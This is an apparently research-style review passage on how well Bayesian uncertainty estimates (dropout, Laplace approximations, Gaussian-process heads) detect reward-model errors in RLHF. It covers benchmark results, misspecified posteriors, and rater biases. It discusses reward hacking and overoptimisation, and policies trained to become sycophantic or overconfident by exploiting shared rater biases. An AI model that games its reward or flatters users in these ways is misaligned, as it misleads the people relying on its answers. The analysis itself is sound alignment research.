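No published experiment appears to have tested Monte Carlo dropout against a gold reward model in this design. Lee and colleagues built a 7-billion-parameter dropout reward model, but used its uncertainty to order and weight training pairs. No one appears to have repeated the Laplace-LoRA experiment with a proxy larger than 70 million parameters. Aouad and colleagues used a far larger gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, but studied how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of data.

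The closest recent experiment, in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, uses an ensemble of ten reward models based on Gemma-2B to give each response a mean score $r$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. A separately trained reward model serves as the gold model. The uncertainty-aware version of PPO maximises $r - \sigma^2\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ instead of $r - \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, so it holds responses with higher variance more closely to the starting policy $\pi_0$. The experiment trained GPT-2 eighty times with each version, far more than is usual in this literature, and gold rewards varied less from run to run when training used the variance.

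A theorem in the same paper gives a reason to expect good variance estimates to help. It assumes that the proxy's errors are Gaussian and independent between responses, with known variances. Under a simplified form of the objective, using the variances rather than ignoring them does not make the trained policy more likely to end up worse than the starting policy. The experiment is less conclusive, because if $\sigma^2$ is above 1 on average, its version of PPO pulls the policy more strongly towards the starting policy, and that alone would make the results more alike. A constant coefficient equal to the average $\sigma^2$ would have been a useful control.

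### What kind of error the design creates

A proxy in this design is trained on labels from the same gold model that later evaluates it. Its errors therefore come from too few comparisons, too much random label noise, or too small a network. More gold labels would remove the first two kinds of error, which are the kinds epistemic uncertainty is supposed to cover, so the design gives a Bayesian estimate favourable conditions.

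A proxy can also be wrong because it is too small. One with 70 million parameters may be unable to match a gold model a hundred times its size, however many labels it gets. With more data, its posterior would narrow around its best-fitting weights, and the predictive variance would shrink while the error stayed. Low variance on a response with this kind of error would not mean that the posterior was badly computed. Because gold labels are easy to generate, an experimenter could identify the errors caused by scarce data by retraining the proxy on many more labels. Those errors would disappear, and the original variance should have been larger on those responses.

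Zhang and colleagues trained the gold model and the proxy on the same pairs of responses, with different labels. The gold model, like the proxy, is therefore extrapolating when it scores a kind of text that none of those pairs contained. The gap between their scores then resembles the disagreement of a two-member ensemble, and an uncertainty estimate can predict that gap even if both models are wrong.

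Most importantly, the design leaves out raters' consistent mistakes, because a preference that the proxy shares with the gold model never counts as an error. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels doesn't reproduce these mistakes, since the flips don't depend on what the responses contain and average out as the data grow.

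## Tests against human and expert labels

Labels from people or from an objective check can expose mistakes that a proxy shares with its gold model, as long as these labels are better than those used to train the proxy. Three published studies have used human or objective labels to test single-model uncertainty on reward models. Together they cover a Bayesian linear head, a Gaussian-process head and dropout. None tests a Laplace approximation over adapters, and only some of their labels are better than an ordinary rater's.

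### How good the labels are

Two of the studies use RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. One of them also uses RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts, each with three good and three bad responses in styles ranging from plain to heavily formatted, so each prompt yields nine pairs. The remaining study uses ratings of single responses from three datasets, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows what determines each label.

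| Test set | What decides the label | Advantage over an ordinary rater |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, code and maths | A correct solution against a faulty one | Large where the fault is hard to see |
| RewardBench, chat | Mostly a stronger model's response against a weaker one's | Small |
| RewardBench, safety | Whether the response should have been a refusal | Little, since this is partly a matter of policy |
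| RM-Bench, code and maths | Unit tests or a known answer | Large |
| RM-Bench, chat | An error planted in a good response | Moderate, since the builders know where the error is |
| HelpSteer | People's ratings of helpfulness | None |
| UltraFeedback | Ratings by GPT-4 | Unclear, since GPT-4 has biases of its own |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A severity level for the harm in a response | None over the labels used in training |

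RM-Bench has the largest share of checkable labels. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), a paper on reward models that write out their reasoning only for difficult cases, lists 757 of its prompts as maths or programming. Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length, on the whole benchmark. Its choices matched 95.7% of the maths labels and 87.8% of the code labels, but only 76.8% of the chat labels. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the maths and code labels are factual and some of the chat labels are debatable.

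A checkable label reveals a rater's mistake only if raters would have made one. Many people can spot a wrong sum, so a reward model that misses it may be too weak to do the arithmetic. Therefore, even the best of these labels don't separate errors the model learned from its raters from errors it makes on its own.

### A linear head against dropout

*RewardUQ* makes the broadest comparison, testing four methods with the same procedure. Two estimate uncertainty from one trained model, using either a Bayesian linear head on a fixed backbone or dropout with 20 masks in a policy trained by DPO. The other two are ensembles, one of 20 small neural-network heads on a shared fixed backbone and one of eight rank-16 LoRA adapters.

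The experiments used ten base models. Six were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other four, with 0.6 to 8 billion, came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series of Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Each method was trained on one of three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 training pairs), a Skywork collection (about 77,000) or the mixture used for the Tulu 3 model (about 273,000). The hyperparameters came from a search on UltraFeedback alone, and all final tests used RewardBench.

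The linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The linear head's results also depended heavily on the backbone. It did very well with the Skywork models, but with general-purpose Qwen3 models, both methods that use a fixed backbone did worse than dropout and the adapter ensemble, which can adapt the backbone to the comparisons.

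That last result probably has more to do with the rewards than with the uncertainty. A backbone trained only to predict text gives a linear head poor features, so the head misjudges more pairs. Developers usually train the whole reward model and fit the posterior afterwards, as Zhang and colleagues did for their last-layer estimate. *RewardUQ* doesn't include this arrangement for its own training sets. The Skywork models come close, but someone else trained them on different and much larger data.

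It is also hard to tell how much of the linear head's lead comes from its variance. A model with no uncertainty would raise its ranking score from 0.40 to 0.62 just by improving its accuracy from 80% to 90%. *RewardUQ* reports in its supplementary results that the Skywork backbones raised both accuracy and the share of pairs on which the model was confident and right, but better rewards alone could produce both increases.

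"Most settings" also includes some in which dropout was not tested. The researchers ran dropout and the adapter ensemble only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, because of the compute these methods need. On the other four base models, they compared the linear head only with the ensemble of small heads. Dropout also used the implicit reward of a DPO policy, while every other method used an explicit reward head. This difference helped or hurt dropout depending on the case, so a lower score for dropout could come from the DPO reward, the dropout masks or both.

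### Intervals of different widths

The comparison also depends on the interval multipliers, which were 2 for dropout and the ensemble of small heads but only 0.5 for the linear head. There is a simple way to avoid this choice. Two intervals with multiplier $\beta$ fail to overlap exactly when

$$\frac{|r-r'|}{u+u'} > \beta,$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the scores and $u$ and $u'$ their standard deviations. Computing an AUROC from this ratio would compare the methods at every possible multiplier at once. Comparing it with the AUROC of $|r-r'|$ alone would then show whether dividing by the uncertainty had helped. *RewardUQ* reports neither.

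A short calculation suggests that the linear head's intervals may contain little information about the comparison itself. With the unweighted curvature $\tilde H$ that *RewardUQ* uses, the average variance of the score gap over the $N$ training pairs is

$$\frac1N\sum_i \Delta_i^\top \tilde H^{-1}\Delta_i = \frac1N\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\tilde H^{-1}(\tilde H - \lambda I)\big) \le \frac dN,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the embedding. Qwen3-4B has 2,560 of them, so with 62,000 pairs the bound is 0.041, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2. Half of that is 0.1, and a score gap of 0.1 means a preference probability of 52.5%. Uncertainty about the gap would hardly ever matter on pairs like these.

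The intervals in *RewardUQ* can still be wide because they use the variance of each single score. On familiar pairs, any extra width must come mostly from features that the two responses share, such as the topic of the prompt. The linear head might then assign high uncertainty to whole prompts rather than to the pairs it is likely to get wrong. On RewardBench, the differences between responses may be less familiar and the variance of the score gap larger, but nobody has published the single-score and gap variances separately.

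With the Skywork backbones, the curvature reflects only the comparisons used to fit the head, not the 26 million used earlier to train the embeddings. If that earlier training introduced errors in the embeddings for some kind of response, the head's variance can't reveal them.

Calibration was reasonable for all four methods. The hyperparameter search accepted only models whose expected calibration error on UltraFeedback's validation pairs was at most 0.05, with a limit of 0.01 for the interval bounds. These limits did not hold on RewardBench's different prompts, where the two errors typically stayed below 0.10 and 0.04. The clearest failure was the ensemble of small heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model, whose bounds became much less well calibrated. Larger models also gained less in ranking score than their accuracy would suggest, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.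 As the models grew, the share of pairs on which they were confident and right rose faster than the share on which they were confident and wrong fell.

### Whether uncertain pairs are the wrong ones

Xu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a Gaussian-process head for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, whose prompts and responses come from other sources. They scored each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any bias toward the first response.

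In a poster about the work, Xu and colleagues give the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy as −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. If these are rank correlations over individual pairs, which would fit the p-values in the paper, they imply an AUROC for detecting wrongly ordered pairs. For an error rate $q$,

$$|\rho| = \sqrt{12\,q(1-q)}\;\big(\mathrm{AUROC}-\tfrac12\big),$$

which gives an AUROC of about 0.68 on RewardBench and 0.64 on RM-Bench. The uncertainty does carry information about errors, then, but a modest amount.

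The overall level of uncertainty was much less informative than the ordering. Uncertainty was above 1.30 for 42.5% of pairs on RewardBench and 44.1% on RM-Bench, and the shares above 1.35, 1.40 and 1.45 were almost as close. Yet the model was wrong about two and a half times as often on RM-Bench. The higher average uncertainty on both benchmarks did indicate that the data were unfamiliar, but not that RM-Bench would be so much harder for the model.

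The main experiment sends the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 and keeps the reward model's answer for the rest. On RewardBench, the reward model alone is 87.3% accurate, and sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 raises accuracy to 92.3%. Sending only the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs raises it to 90.6%, about two thirds of that improvement. Sending the same number of pairs chosen at random raises it to 88.2%, less than a fifth of the improvement. On RM-Bench, accuracy is 68.0% for the reward model alone, 77.1% when 44.1% of pairs are sent at random, 81.9% when the most uncertain 44.1% are sent, and 88.1% when all are sent.

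An estimate could achieve this just by being higher on whole categories where the reward model is weak, such as maths. The results for separate categories argue against that explanation. On RM-Bench, at each of the three larger routing shares, accuracy was higher than with random routing in all four categories: chat, maths, code and safety. Both methods send the same total number of pairs. If the uncertain pairs included more maths than a random selection would, they must have included less of something else, and accuracy in that category still rose by more. So the uncertainty must have been picking out better candidates within at least one category. (The exception is the smallest share, 2% of pairs, where maths and code did very slightly worse than with random routing.)

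I find the split by difficulty more worrying. In RM-Bench, a pair is hard when the wrong response has the more elaborate style, and easy when the right one does. The reward model got 87.2% of easy pairs right but only 44.9% of hard ones, so on hard pairs it preferred the more elaborate, wrong response more often than not. The table shows how much of DeepSeek-R1's full improvement each kind of routing achieved, calculated from the accuracies that Xu and colleagues report.

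| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Easy: uncertain / random | Normal: uncertain / random | Hard: uncertain / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 28% / 12% | 22% / 11% | 13% / 9% |
| 26.7% | 62% / 32% | 49% / 26% | 35% / 27% |
| 44.1% | 94% / 56% | 77% / 48% | 60% / 42% |

At the two smaller shares, choosing by uncertainty was about twice as effective as choosing at random on easy and normal pairs, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times as effective on hard pairs, where the reward model made most of its mistakes. These mistakes most resemble overoptimisation, since a policy that learns to write elaborately formatted answers would exploit the same weakness.

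The results also don't show that the Gaussian process was necessary, because sending the stronger judge the pairs with the smallest score gaps might have worked as well. Xu and colleagues expect a stronger judge to add little on pairs that divide raters, which is a reason to select pairs by variance rather than by gap. They could compare the two methods without training anything, because their model outputs the variance and the gap for every pair.

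They also used the combined system to train a policy, with similar caveats to the earlier downstream experiments. Routing 18.3% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 by uncertainty gave a win rate of 29.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts judged by a language model. Routing about as many at random gave 28.5%, and no routing gave 28.1%. But routing 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, which is lower than no routing. Replacing some of the reward model's verdicts with better ones should not make the policy worse, so differences of one or two points here may well be noise.

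### Dropout on human and AI ratings

The most detailed numbers for dropout come from Pan and colleagues, who test their own method, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling* (UARM), against a dozen others. UARM predicts several quantiles of the rating a response will receive and uses the width of the resulting interval as its uncertainty. All the methods start from the same Llama-3-based reward model and predict ratings directly instead of learning from comparisons. The table compares results on the half of the test responses where dropout's uncertainty was lowest with an ordinary model's results on a random half.

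| Ratings | Mean squared error: random half | Mean squared error: dropout's half | $R^2$: random half | $R^2$: dropout's half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.437 | 0.357 | 0.369 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.949 | 0.563 | 0.607 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.073 | 0.850 | 0.863 |

UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF show the same pattern as HelpSteer. Squared error is much lower in the half of responses that dropout is most certain about, but $R^2$ barely changes. This implies that the ratings in that half varied less, by 29% on UltraFeedback and 54% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the fall in squared error comes from this narrower spread. A method can lower squared error this way by being certain about the most common kind of response, such as harmless ones in a safety dataset.

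Among the methods with an uncertainty estimate, dropout had the lowest $R^2$ on every dataset. On squared error, it ranked sixth of thirteen on HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. UARM ranked first on every measure and every dataset. New methods often win in the papers that introduce them, and UARM's designers had more reason to refine it than to refine dropout. They also report errors only for the most certain half of responses, so UARM could win this comparison by predicting better on all responses, even if its uncertainty ranking were no better than dropout's.

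The test labels also give UARM an advantage. They come from the same source as the training ratings, so errors usually occur on ratings that are hard to predict, perhaps because raters differ on that kind of response. UARM's interval is designed to include this randomness. The spread across dropout masks is supposed to measure only what the model hasn't learned, which may be a small part of the error when test responses resemble the training ones. Dropout's poor result and UARM's good one are therefore weak evidence of how either method would do on unfamiliar responses.

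Pan and colleagues also list variational Bayesian last layers among the methods they compare with, but their results table has no row for them. As far as I can tell, there are therefore no published figures for this method on reward data.

### An earlier comparison in a bandit

*On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) compared dropout, a Laplace approximation and a last-layer Laplace approximation on a language model that predicts rewards. The model was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the task was comment moderation. The task was set up as a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which a system repeatedly receives some context, picks an action and learns the reward for that action only. At each of 100 steps, the model received 32 comments and chose whether to publish each one. Publishing an acceptable comment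 earned 1, publishing a toxic one earned −0.5, and withholding any comment earned 0.5.

With these rewards, publishing is the better choice if the chance that a comment is toxic is below one third. But the model learns about toxicity only from the comments it publishes. If a few bad early outcomes make its predicted reward for publishing too low, it may stop publishing and never get the data to correct that prediction. Felicioni and colleagues observed runs in which a model that always took the action with the higher predicted reward got stuck on the worse action.

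The alternative they tested is *Thompson sampling*. For each comment, the system draws one set of weights from its approximate posterior and acts as if those weights were correct. When the posterior is wide, the draws differ and the system tries both actions. As data accumulate, the posterior should narrow and the choices become more consistent. They measured success by *regret*, the average reward lost compared with the best possible policy.

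They averaged 20 runs on each of four datasets. Three contained hateful or offensive posts, and the fourth contained film reviews, with negative reviews standing in for toxic comments. Last-layer Laplace had the lowest regret on all four. A Laplace approximation over all the weights, using only the diagonal of the curvature, beat the model without uncertainty on the three datasets of posts and matched it on film reviews. Dropout beat the model without uncertainty on two datasets and matched it on the other two. Last-layer Laplace also had the lowest regret with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters, which was tested on one dataset.

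The experiment suited dropout fairly well, because GPT-2's developers had pretrained it at the same dropout rate, 0.1. However, Felicioni and colleagues did not tune this rate, although they tuned settings for the other methods on one of the four datasets.

This is useful history, but the reward differs greatly from a preference-trained one. A fixed rule computes it from a content label, and the model is trained directly on that number. Without comparisons, the scores have no arbitrary constant, and the problem of features shared by both responses doesn't arise. People wrote all the comments, and no policy was being trained toward text that the model would overrate. The diagonal approximation also differs from Laplace-LoRA, which covers only the adapters but keeps some of the covariance within each matrix.

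Regret is a poor measure of whether the model is uncertain about the comments it gets wrong. The system can escape premature pessimism just by publishing some comments that it expects to be toxic, and almost any source of randomness will make it do that. The main comparison doesn't include a policy that explores at random, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from being uncertain about the right comments.

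### Comparisons that are still missing

No published study appears to have tested all three kinds of estimate on the same reward model. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), which proposes a way to add uncertainty estimates to finished models, tests dropout and Laplace-LoRA on language models but last-layer Laplace only on image classifiers. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares dropout with a Laplace approximation over adapters, an ensemble and several newer Bayesian adapters. Neither comparison appears to involve a reward model, so neither deals with paired responses or scores that have no fixed zero point.

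Better labels are available than those used in most of these experiments. RewardBench 2 (2025) tests whether a reward model can find the one good response among four, and it includes maths problems and instructions that a program can check. HelpSteer3-Preference, from the same year, uses specialist annotators for scientific and programming questions. There seem to be no published results on either for a Bayesian last layer, Laplace-LoRA or Monte Carlo dropout. On RM-Bench, where many of the correct answers can be checked, the only result is for the Gaussian-process head.

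No existing benchmark tests uncertainty separately on pairs where experts and ordinary raters agree and pairs where they disagree. Researchers could run this test if ordinary raters also judged the pairs in an expert-labelled dataset like HelpSteer3. A reward model trained on the ordinary raters' labels will get many of the disputed pairs wrong because it learned the raters' mistakes, while its errors on the other pairs must have some other cause. Reporting the AUROC for each set of pairs would show which of these errors the uncertainty can detect.

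## Why a reward model can be wrong and certain

Trusting an uncertainty estimate means assuming that a reward model's errors come from a shortage of relevant comparisons and that the approximate posterior is wide wherever comparisons are scarce. If both assumptions hold, a score is likely to be wrong when its margin is wide and right when its margin is narrow.

A wide uncertainty margin is a useful warning as long as scarce data cause some of the reward model's errors, but a narrow one is reassuring only if scarce data cause nearly all of them.

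Whether the posterior is wide where data are scarce depends on the method, the prior and the embedding, and dropout can entirely miss the uncertainty about an untested feature. Better approximations could fix much of this, but they can't correct consistent errors by the raters, because even an exact posterior learns from the raters' choices.

### Raters who prefer a confident tone

Suppose each training pair contains a confident and a hedged version of the same answer, and a single feature is 1 for confident and 0 for hedged. The raters give this feature a weight of +0.5, so they choose the confident version 62% of the time. Experts, who know how often such answers are wrong, would give it a weight of −0.5 and choose the confident version 38% of the time. With a prior precision of 1, the posterior changes as follows.

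| Rater comparisons | Learned weight | Posterior standard deviation | Distance from the experts' weight | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 48 |

The extra comparisons remove nearly all of the model's uncertainty about how much the raters like a confident tone, but its error stays at 1.

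This small error can have a large effect on a policy. Suppose the starting policy writes half of its answers confidently, and a developer trains it with a KL coefficient of 0.1. The optimal policy then writes about 99% of its answers confidently. Subtracting one posterior standard deviation from the confident version's advantage lowers that share to 94% if the raters supplied 100 comparisons, but leaves it at about 99% if they supplied 10,000, so the penalty does less to reduce the effect of the error as biased data accumulate.

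Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this amplification. Let $g$ be 1 if a response has some unwanted property and 0 otherwise. For a given prompt, training changes the frequency of that property by

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

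The property becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the exponentiated reward across the starting policy's responses. The formula for best-of-$n$ sampling is similar, but uses a power of the reward's rank instead of the exponential. Shapira and colleagues apply both formulas to *sycophancy*, which they define as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed or implied. Only the learned reward enters these formulas, so a posterior can reduce the amplification only if its width changes the reward that the policy optimises.

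### Where a misspecified posterior settles

A statistical model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior then concentrates on a limited set of parameter values, which may contain more than one point. When there is a single best fit, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, describe both where the posterior goes and how wide it is. It shrinks towards

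$$\theta^\dagger = \arg\min_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}}\,\|\,P_\theta),$$

the setting whose predictions come closest to the distribution of the data. Its covariance approaches $(NV)^{-1}$, where $V$ is the curvature of this divergence at $\theta^\dagger$. In the tone example $V$ is 0.235, which gives the standard deviation of 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons.

For a reward model, $P_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the raters' choices. The weight +0.5 reproduces that distribution exactly, so the Bradley–Terry model in the example is misspecified only as a model of what experts want. Its predictions would match new comparisons from the same raters, so a calibration test on those comparisons would not reveal this error.

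When raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the posterior can also have the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of estimating the mean of Gaussian data with an assumed standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the posterior is still centred correctly, but its 95% intervals contain the true mean only 49% of the time.

A reward model's posterior can also be too narrow when a few raters each label many pairs. Suppose 20 raters supply the 10,000 comparisons, and their weights on tone vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average weight would then vary across groups of 20 raters with a standard deviation of about 0.11. A posterior that treats all the comparisons as independent would have a standard deviation of 0.02.

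*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) covers misspecified models with a concave log-likelihood and a log-concave prior. A linear head with the Bradley–Terry loss and a Gaussian prior meets both requirements, although the posterior narrows only in directions that the comparisons cover. A posterior over adapters doesn't meet them, because the loss can have several minima.

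Making the model more flexible doesn't avoid the problem. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that posteriors over models with infinitely many parameters also concentrate near the best available fit to the data. A more flexible reward model would fit the raters' mistakes more closely.

### Biases in current reward models

Recent reward models do prefer wrong answers for reasons such as length and tone. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one was from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older model based on DeBERTa.

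A test for bias against hedging added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, although admitting doubt should raise a wrong answer's score.

The sycophancy test used only questions on which the reward model ranked the right answer first on its own, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of these questions, so a simple lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors.

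Length affected older and newer models differently. On school maths problems, the DeBERTa model favoured verbose correct answers, which averaged 477 words, over incorrect answers of about 184 words. When the correct answers were short, it did no better than chance. Several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. The reversal suggests that the models learned the bias from their data.

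The source of the other biases is less clear. Even the Skywork models' very large training set might include few pairs with a hedged right answer and a direct wrong one. The error would then come from scarce data after all, and a good posterior should be wide for such pairs. However, some evidence suggests that the labels themselves favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, in which responses that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred.

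AI labels can have the same fault. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that computes a weighted sum of scores for named qualities. Its training labels came from the language model Gemma, which followed a written constitution that discourages sycophancy. The reward model still learned a positive weight for sycophancy.

None of these studies appears to report a Bayesian uncertainty for the biased cases. The "uncertainty" that Fein and colleagues measure is hedged wording in the answers. The closest evidence comes from the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where routing by Xu and colleagues' Gaussian-process uncertainty did only modestly better than random routing.

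The missing test would take little work, because *RewardUQ* already fits Bayesian heads to Skywork-Reward-V2 models, and Fein and colleagues have published their data. Someone could compute the variance of the score gap on the hedged and sycophantic pairs, then compare the pairs the model gets right with those it gets wrong. Higher variance on the wrong pairs would suggest that the posterior detects these errors. If the variance were equally low on both, developers would know that low variance offers no protection against these biases.

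### Assuming that uncertainty bounds the error

Some work takes the connection between uncertainty and error as an assumption. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, assumes that the expected gap between the proxy reward $\hat R$ and the true reward $R^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[|\hat R - R^*|\big] \le f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h),$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among several value estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among annotators, and $f$ increases with both.

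As written, the assumption rules out almost nothing. If no error is larger than 10, then $f = 10 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$ satisfies it, even if the uncertainty is unrelated to the error. The assumption is useful only if $f$ is small when both kinds of disagreement are small. The biased raters are a counterexample to that stronger version. They all like a confident tone, so models trained on enough of their choices will agree with one another while the error stays at 1.

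Singha's main experiment uses small grid worlds in which an agent can reach a goal or visit traps that give a misleading reward. The method divides the estimated value of each action by a number that grows with the two kinds of disagreement. On the largest grid, trap visits fell from about 4,290 with a standard algorithm to 274 with this method. But the noisiest of the three simulated annotators has a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the experiment's design ensures that disagreement identifies the traps. The published formulas also centre every annotator on the true reward, which leaves out mistakes that annotators share.

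This doesn't explain the whole improvement. In a smaller comparison, discounting only by the disagreement among value estimates reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4. But the experiments cover only grid worlds and simulated robots. Singha also acknowledges that the method will preserve any systematic discrimination in the human feedback.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) instead assumes that the learned rewards are a draw from $\mathcal N(r^*, \Sigma)$. The errors can then be large and correlated, but each must have mean zero. In the paper's three-action example, the worst action happens to have both the highest estimated reward and the widest interval. A policy that ignores the variances has a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, and one that uses them has a 0.15% chance. If the worst action had a high estimate because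 of a bias shared by all the raters, its interval could be the narrowest of the three, and a policy that uses the variances would then favour it.

Training several reward models on the same comparisons doesn't test for such a bias. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten this way, each scoring responses from 1 to 20. Across the ten, the variance of the score gap between two responses averaged 2.37 for chat and only 0.09 for reasoning. Their close agreement on reasoning doesn't rule out a mistake that all ten learned from the same data.

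### How selection favours errors that the estimate misses

An uncertainty penalty also changes which errors matter. Suppose a response's proxy score is

$$r = c + \tfrac12 t + v,$$

where $c$ is the quality of its content, $t$ is how confident it sounds, and $v$ is an error from scarce data. All three are independent with a standard deviation of 1. Experts would score the response $c - \tfrac12 t$. The table shows the average winner of best-of-12,500 sampling, first with the plain proxy and then with an ideal correction that removes $v$ entirely.

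| Average for the selected response | Plain proxy | After removing $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Content quality, $c$ | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Confident tone, $t$ | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Error from scarce data, $v$ | 2.6 | 0 |
| Experts' score, $c - \tfrac12 t$ | 1.95 | 2.6 |
| Total overrating, $t + v$ | 3.9 | 1.7 |

The correction improves the selected response and more than halves the overrating. But the response sounds more confident, because responses can no longer score higher through $v$ and selection depends more on the other two terms. All the remaining overrating comes from tone, to which a posterior trained on many biased comparisons would assign little uncertainty. A real penalty can use only the likely size of $v$, so it would help less.

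In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed a similar shift in a trained policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to response length from the reward. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed during training.

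They did not test an uncertainty penalty, but such a penalty also edits the reward and leaves other errors in place. They prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or makes the policy worse, even if the tester knows the true reward. A high AUROC on RewardBench is therefore compatible with all three outcomes. Testers need to examine the responses the policy produces after the correction, and measure tone and sycophancy as well as the property the correction targeted.

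The calculation above also supports the main reply to this objection, that uncertainty can be useful without detecting every error. It can still flag unfamiliar responses if the posterior is wider for them. Similarly, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that even when a language model's own answers to questions seemed confident, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. However, that signal comes from comparing models that may make different mistakes, and a posterior around one reward model can't provide that comparison.

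### Modelling the raters

Another reply is to change the likelihood to allow for unreliable raters. The simplest version assumes that a rater's choice is flipped at random with some probability $\varepsilon$. This makes the tone example worse. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an observed preference of 62% implies an underlying preference of 70%, and the learned weight rises from 0.5 to 0.87. When $\varepsilon$ is below one half, random flips weaken the observed preference but don't reverse it, so correcting for them makes the raters' estimated preference for a confident tone even stronger than their choices suggest.

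A more suitable model separates the weight that experts would give, $\theta$, from the raters' bias, $b$, so that the raters' choices depend on $\theta + b$. Suppose both have Gaussian priors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The comparisons determine only the sum, which is 0.5, however many the raters make. The posterior for $\theta$ has a mean of 0.25, and its standard deviation never falls below 0.71. The experts' weight of −0.5 is now about one standard deviation from the mean, so the model's uncertainty is large enough to account for its error.

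This works only if developers choose the right features and a realistic size for the bias. If they allowed a bias of this size on every feature, the model could never become confident about anything from ordinary comparisons. If they gave $b$ a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior for $\theta$ would centre on 0.495 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the experts' weight would be ten standard deviations away. Rater comparisons can't guide these choices, because they contain no information about how the sum divides between $\theta$ and $b$.

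Developers who know the direction of a bias can correct it directly. *From Constitutions to Control* gives sycophancy its own coefficient, which developers can change or prevent from becoming positive. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level and otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible. This penalty requires a way to recognise when a response agrees with the user and when the user is wrong.

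### Adding expert labels

Expert labels supply the missing information, but mixing them into the training set wastes most of it. If a developer adds 500 expert comparisons to the 10,000 from raters, the weight on tone falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. Reversing its sign would take more than 10,000 expert comparisons. With the separate bias term, 100 expert comparisons bring the estimate of $\theta$ to −0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

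Recalibrating the posterior with expert labels has a similar difficulty. The standard deviation for tone would have to be almost 50 times as large to match the error, but applying that factor to the whole posterior would also make the model uncertain about every preference on which raters and experts agree. The correction therefore has to be specific to tone, which requires enough expert-labeled pairs that differ in tone.

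Fein and colleagues use a few labels to correct reward models' bias against hedging. They take the difference between the average embeddings of hedged and direct answers, and remove that direction from every embedding before the reward head scores it. This reduced the bias in all five models, with little effect on average accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work for sycophancy, where they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

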